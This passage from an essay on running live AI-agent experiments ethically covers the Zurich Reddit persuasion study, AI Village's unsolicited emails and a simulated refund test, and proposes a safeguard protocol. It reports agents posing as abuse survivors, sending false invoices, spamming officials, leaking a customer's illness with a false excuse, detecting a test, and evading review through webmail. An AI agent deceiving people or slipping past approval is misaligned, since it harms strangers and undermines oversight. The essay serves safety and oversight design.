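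By these standards, Bottleneck Labs should have asked the people who run Hacker News before G.R. Hawk collected job seekers' addresses there, and given each job seeker an explanation afterwards. It would also have had trouble justifying a live trial over other methods. A live trial may be the only way to learn whether people will buy a résumé rewrite, but a simulation can show whether an agent sends false invoices.

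### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich's review process didn't prevent a scandal. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers there posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The bots made more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Some posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

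Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They also said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. That means a person read an AI-generated comment written as if by a sexual assault survivor and let it stand. Human approval is a weak safeguard if the reviewer wants the experiment to go ahead and has no clear standard to apply.

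Ho (2025) reports that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed a project of four studies, including the chatbot trial, on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee warned that the trial would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding. A press article reproduced by the AI Incident Database adds that the committee advised the researchers to follow the forum's rules. The researchers broke those rules, which banned AI-generated comments. According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), the moderators also say the researchers changed strategy during the study without consulting the committee.

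After more than a month of talks with the researchers, the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in late April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the project, calling the risks minimal and the insights important. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish and that the committee promised a stricter review process. Their draft had reported that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. Without publication, the study would never go through peer review, even though the forum's members had already borne its harms.

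The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum. Researchers using this method can't tell whether the original poster would have changed his mind, but they don't have to deceive anyone.

Hurst says she would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing, but might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist. Agents make this problem worse because even the operator doesn't know at launch what the agent will be sending two days later, so a review before launch has to include a way to intervene afterward.

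### How AI Village changed its rules

AI Village, whose agents have email accounts but no survival rule, developed such a mechanism by trial and error. In November 2025, AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reported that the project's Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists within two weeks. Most contained factual errors. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails can't have reached anyone.

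A month later the operators set the goal "Do random acts of kindness!" The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and teachers, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, was among those who complained.

The angriest complaint came from Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and received his email on Christmas Day. Willison (2025) reconstructed what happened from the project's public records in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's email address through a public code change on GitHub, where adding ".patch" to the URL reveals the author's email. It sent its message about six minutes later and recorded this as its third act of kindness that day. The email disclosed that an AI had written it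 and warned that the project publishes such conversations by default, but Pike still wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry.

The operators first added a line to the agents' prompt telling them not to send unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, conceded that they should probably have done this sooner, when the agents began writing to charities. Willison first thought the operators should take away the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for free webmail elsewhere.

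By June 2026, the operators had added a tool that agents must use to request approval before contacting a real person or posting on a website meant for people. The agent submits the recipient and the text. Binksmith explains that staff approve a request only if they expect the message to provide substantial value to the recipient, because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Agents don't need approval to answer people who wrote to them first, or to contact other AIs.

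This is a much better standard than checking that a message is harmless, which the email Pike received arguably was. But when staff turn down a request, the software only prompts the agent not to send the message, so an agent that ignored the prompt could still send it.

The exemption for other AIs also burdens the people who run platforms for agents. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments, which the platform's operator has to store.

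It's hard to tell how much the new rules reduced what the agents achieved. The agents raised $510 for charity in 2026, compared with about $2,000 the year before. In the blog post *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, one of the agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), claimed that an order against unsolicited outreach had forced a "major pivot". Tekofsky mainly blames a loss of human interest, since spectators could no longer chat with the agents and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. Even if the rule explained the whole drop of about $1,490, that is little next to the roughly $10,000 a month the project costs to run.

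### Six assistants and an impossible refund

In October 2026 Matilda Glynn-Henley tested how far AI agents would go, but did not let them contact anyone. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes how she told six AI assistants to recover £350 for a cancelled train from London to Glasgow, a week after the 28-day claim period had ended. An imaginary customer told each one to try everything, said she didn't care what it took, and then became unavailable.

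The agents could read the live web, but the software intercepted every email and web form they sent. A single language model wrote the replies, playing the train company, the bank, the politicians and everybody else. It used researched profiles of the organisations and a memory of earlier messages. Each run could last up to twelve simulated weeks.

Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days. Vals AI says 69 of them went to officials, councillors and the press, but its breakdown adds up to 72: 50 to the local MP's office, 18 to councillors, three to the Department for Transport and one to the press. Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight messages in twelve weeks. GPT-6 Astra wrote 14 times to free legal clinics at universities.

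Some of the other conduct was worse than Grok's persistence. Claude Fable 5.1 found an email about the illness of the customer's mother, told five organisations about the illness, and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented excuses for why the customer couldn't complete the bank's identity checks, saying first that she was abroad and then that she had no phone signal. The bank received 152 messages from the six agents but opened no dispute, and nobody got a refund.

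The counts do not reliably show how often the models would do this in real life. Glynn-Henley ran each model only once, and TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* reports that Gemini detected the test after a web form produced an error. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* adds that the simulated recipients answered quickly and that the software prompted agents to continue after they had finished. Both may have increased the number of messages.

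### What interception keeps and what it loses

Intercepting agents' emails preserves most of the evidence about how they behave. Glynn-Henley could see whom each agent chose to write to, compare its claims with the customer's inbox, and repeat the test with one sentence of the instructions changed. In a live test, an MP's staff would have had to deal with 50 emails about one train ticket, and five real organisations would have learned about a private illness, a disclosure that could not be undone.

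The main limitation of testing with simulated customers is that it can't measure real demand. A language model playing a customer has no money to spend and no problem to solve, so its decision to buy reflects only what such a customer would plausibly write. If Quinn had sold ten code audits to simulated programmers, nobody would have learned whether any real programmer wanted one.

A simulation may also be too easy. Outside it, agents run into spam filters, failed logins and puzzles meant to exclude bots, and Quinn's invoices began with an email limit. Designers can add the obstacles they know about, but Tekofsky argues in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that open-ended live trials reveal behaviour that standard tests might miss.

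Trials with people who know about the experiment fall in between. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes an earlier trial in which Claude ran a small business in the company's office, where most of the customers were staff. After the complaints in December, the AI Village agents built a prototype of a platform where people could opt in to acts of kindness. An operator could similarly recruit people willing to receive agents' offers. These volunteers would spend real money, but they would probably be more curious about AI than most people, so they would buy some things for the novelty.

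A sensible order is therefore to test conduct in simulation first, and then to test demand on a small number of real people.

### A protocol for a $300 run

Suppose an operator wants to give an agent $300 and 72 hours to sell a $49 service, and to charge the cost of the model to the agent's balance. Each safeguard in the table addresses a problem that has already occurred.

| Safeguard | What went wrong without it | Setting for this run |
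|---|---|---|
| Simulation first | Bottleneck Labs learned about its agents' invoices from complaints | 20 short simulated runs, each starting when the email provider refuses to send more |
| Hard spending cap | A hobbyist's agent ran up a $6,531 cloud bill | $300 in total, including at most $3 an hour for the model; no refills |
| Limit on new contacts | Seven agents sent 2,797 emails; Grok sent 50 to one simulated office | 20 new people a day, 60 in all, with one message each unless they reply |
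| Human approval | Quinn sent 50 bills for work nobody had ordered | A person approves every first message and every invoice |
| Watched complaints address | ColonistOne itself answered a complaint about its conduct | A person checks the inbox every hour from 9:00 to 17:00; the agent can send nothing outside those hours |
| Stopping rule | MJ Rathbun ran for six days after its attack on Scott Shambaugh | Stop at zero, at 72 hours, at the third complaint, or at the first bill or lie that reaches a stranger |
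| Money for redress | Quinn billed $12,350 and had started with $300 | $300 that the agent can't touch; at most five unpaid or unfulfilled orders |
| Publication of null results | Successful agents get attention and failures often don't | The operator commits before launch to publish the result and the number of runs |

The simulated runs should start at the point of temptation because that makes them cheap. If each run costs $5, 20 runs cost $100. Two of Bottleneck Labs' seven agents sent false invoices. If that were the true rate, 20 runs would all miss the problem about one time in 800. But if only 4% of runs went wrong, 20 runs would miss it 44% of the time, so a clean result doesn't justify dropping the other safeguards.

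At $3 an hour, the model would cost up to $216 over three days, leaving $84 for everything else. The August agents cost about $5.60 an hour each, so this agent would need to use a cheaper model or spend more time idle.

The agent must not be able to send anything until a reviewer approves it. It can draft an email or an invoice, but the passwords needed to send it should be in a separate program that the agent can't change. That program should also block webmail sites and public comment forms, which the agent could otherwise use to avoid review in the way Willison described. The reviewer can judge emails by AI Village's test of substantial value to the recipient, and should ask to see the customer's order before approving an invoice. A reviewer from outside the project would be better, given what the Zurich researchers approved.

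The limits also keep the number of people affected small. If 60 people each spend 30 seconds on an email, the run takes half an hour of strangers' time. At the August average of 400 emails per agent, the run would take more than three hours. Everyone contacted should get a short debriefing afterwards, with a link to remove their replies from the published records.

Five orders at $49 come to $245, so the $300 reserve could cover refunds for all of them even if the agent had already spent the money on computing.

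Reviewing 60 messages at two minutes each would take two hours, and 24 inbox checks at five minutes each would take another two. At $30 an hour, that is $120. With $100 for simulation and the agent's $300, the operator would spend at most $520 and get the reserve back if nothing went wrong. Bottleneck Labs lost about $456 per agent in August, so the safeguards wouldn't make such a run unaffordable.

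The contact limit does make the run less informative. If none of the 60 people buys, the true sales rate could still be as high as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Null results are therefore worth publishing, because ten similar runs with no sales among 600 people would lower that upper limit to 0.5%. This is just enough to rule out one sale per 190 emails, the rate at which a $49 audit would roughly make up for the recipients' lost time. One operator could get the same evidence by sending 600 emails, but it would be better to learn of any complaints after the first 60.

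### Who could enforce it

No single organisation can enforce the whole protocol, and those with the most power over an agent mostly act after something has gone wrong. Model providers commonly forbid spam and fraud in their usage policies. They could also require any customer whose agent contacts strangers to name a responsible person and keep an approval queue. But the queue would be hard for them to check, and an operator can switch providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

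Payment and email companies can enforce some safeguards automatically. A payment company could hold the first few invoices from a new account until the customer confirms the order, which would have caught Quinn's bills without anyone reading its reasoning. This hold would slow down honest new businesses a little. An email provider could count new recipients as well as messages, so that an agent could write freely to ten customers it was already talking to but would have to wait before emailing a hundredth stranger.

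A platform that hosts agents can also set one rule for all of them. Besides limiting how many iLands agents write to the same person, PawLogic could make approval the default for first messages. Even if each agent wrote to only one new person a month, there would be about 2,700 requests a day, and reading them at two minutes each would take 90 hours. The platform would have to charge for approval or allow fewer requests, and either seems fair when the alternative is to leave strangers to screen the messages themselves.

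AI Village would face the same problem on a smaller scale. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes it as 27 agents running eight hours a day. If each agent asked for approval once an hour, the 216 daily requests would take a reviewer more than seven hours.

Funders can ask for the protocol before they pay, because that is when the operator has the most reason to agree. At almost no cost to itself, a grant-maker could require every run it supports to have a redress fund and a complaints address.

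University ethics boards have no authority over companies or hobbyists. Even at Zurich, the researchers were free to ignore the ethics committee's sound advice, so universities should make approval binding and require a new review when a study's design changes. Journals could refuse studies that skipped review, which would deter academics because they need publications. Hobbyists could still post their results anywhere. Companies and hobbyists can follow the same guidance as researchers, however. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research lists several guides, including the Association of Internet Researchers' ethical guidelines.

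### Approval, autonomy and careless operators

Requiring approval changes the results, but it leaves the agent's choices intact if the software records each request before the reviewer sees it. A request to bill 50 strangers reveals as much about the agent whether or not anyone sends the bills. This addresses the objection that an agent that has to ask permission isn't autonomous, so the protocol would destroy what the experiment is meant to test. The reviewer should only accept or reject messages, because rewriting them would add a person's skill to the agent's.

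The sales figures are more vulnerable to the reviewer's influence. If an agent drafts 200 emails and the reviewer picks the best 60, the reviewer's judgement may account for many of the sales. The reviewer could instead reject only messages that fail the written standard, and the program could choose 60 at random from the rest. The operator should also publish how many messages failed, because an agent that makes three sales with 150 rejected messages has shown much less business sense than one that makes three sales with five.

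An experiment with human review can't show what an agent would do unsupervised. Researchers can study that in simulation, though the agent may recognise the test. Some uncertainty will remain, but members of the public haven't agreed to take part in experiments to resolve it. Companies also require employees to get approval before sending large bills, and few people would conclude from this that the employees can't think for themselves.

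The other objection is that careless operators will ignore any protocol, so it will burden only the careful ones. Some operators certainly will ignore it. But Bottleneck Labs and AI Village both changed their practices after complaints, and both had seen warning signs at least a month earlier. With a standard list of safeguards, they might have acted on those signs before more strangers got involved.

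The software's default settings matter more for operators who won't read such a list, because keeping the defaults takes the least effort. If OpenClaw and the Automaton came with a contact limit, a spending cap and an approval queue switched on, careless operators would mostly follow the protocol without knowing it. Someone determined to send spam could switch these off, since the Automaton's code is public, and only the payment, email and model companies could then stop the agent.
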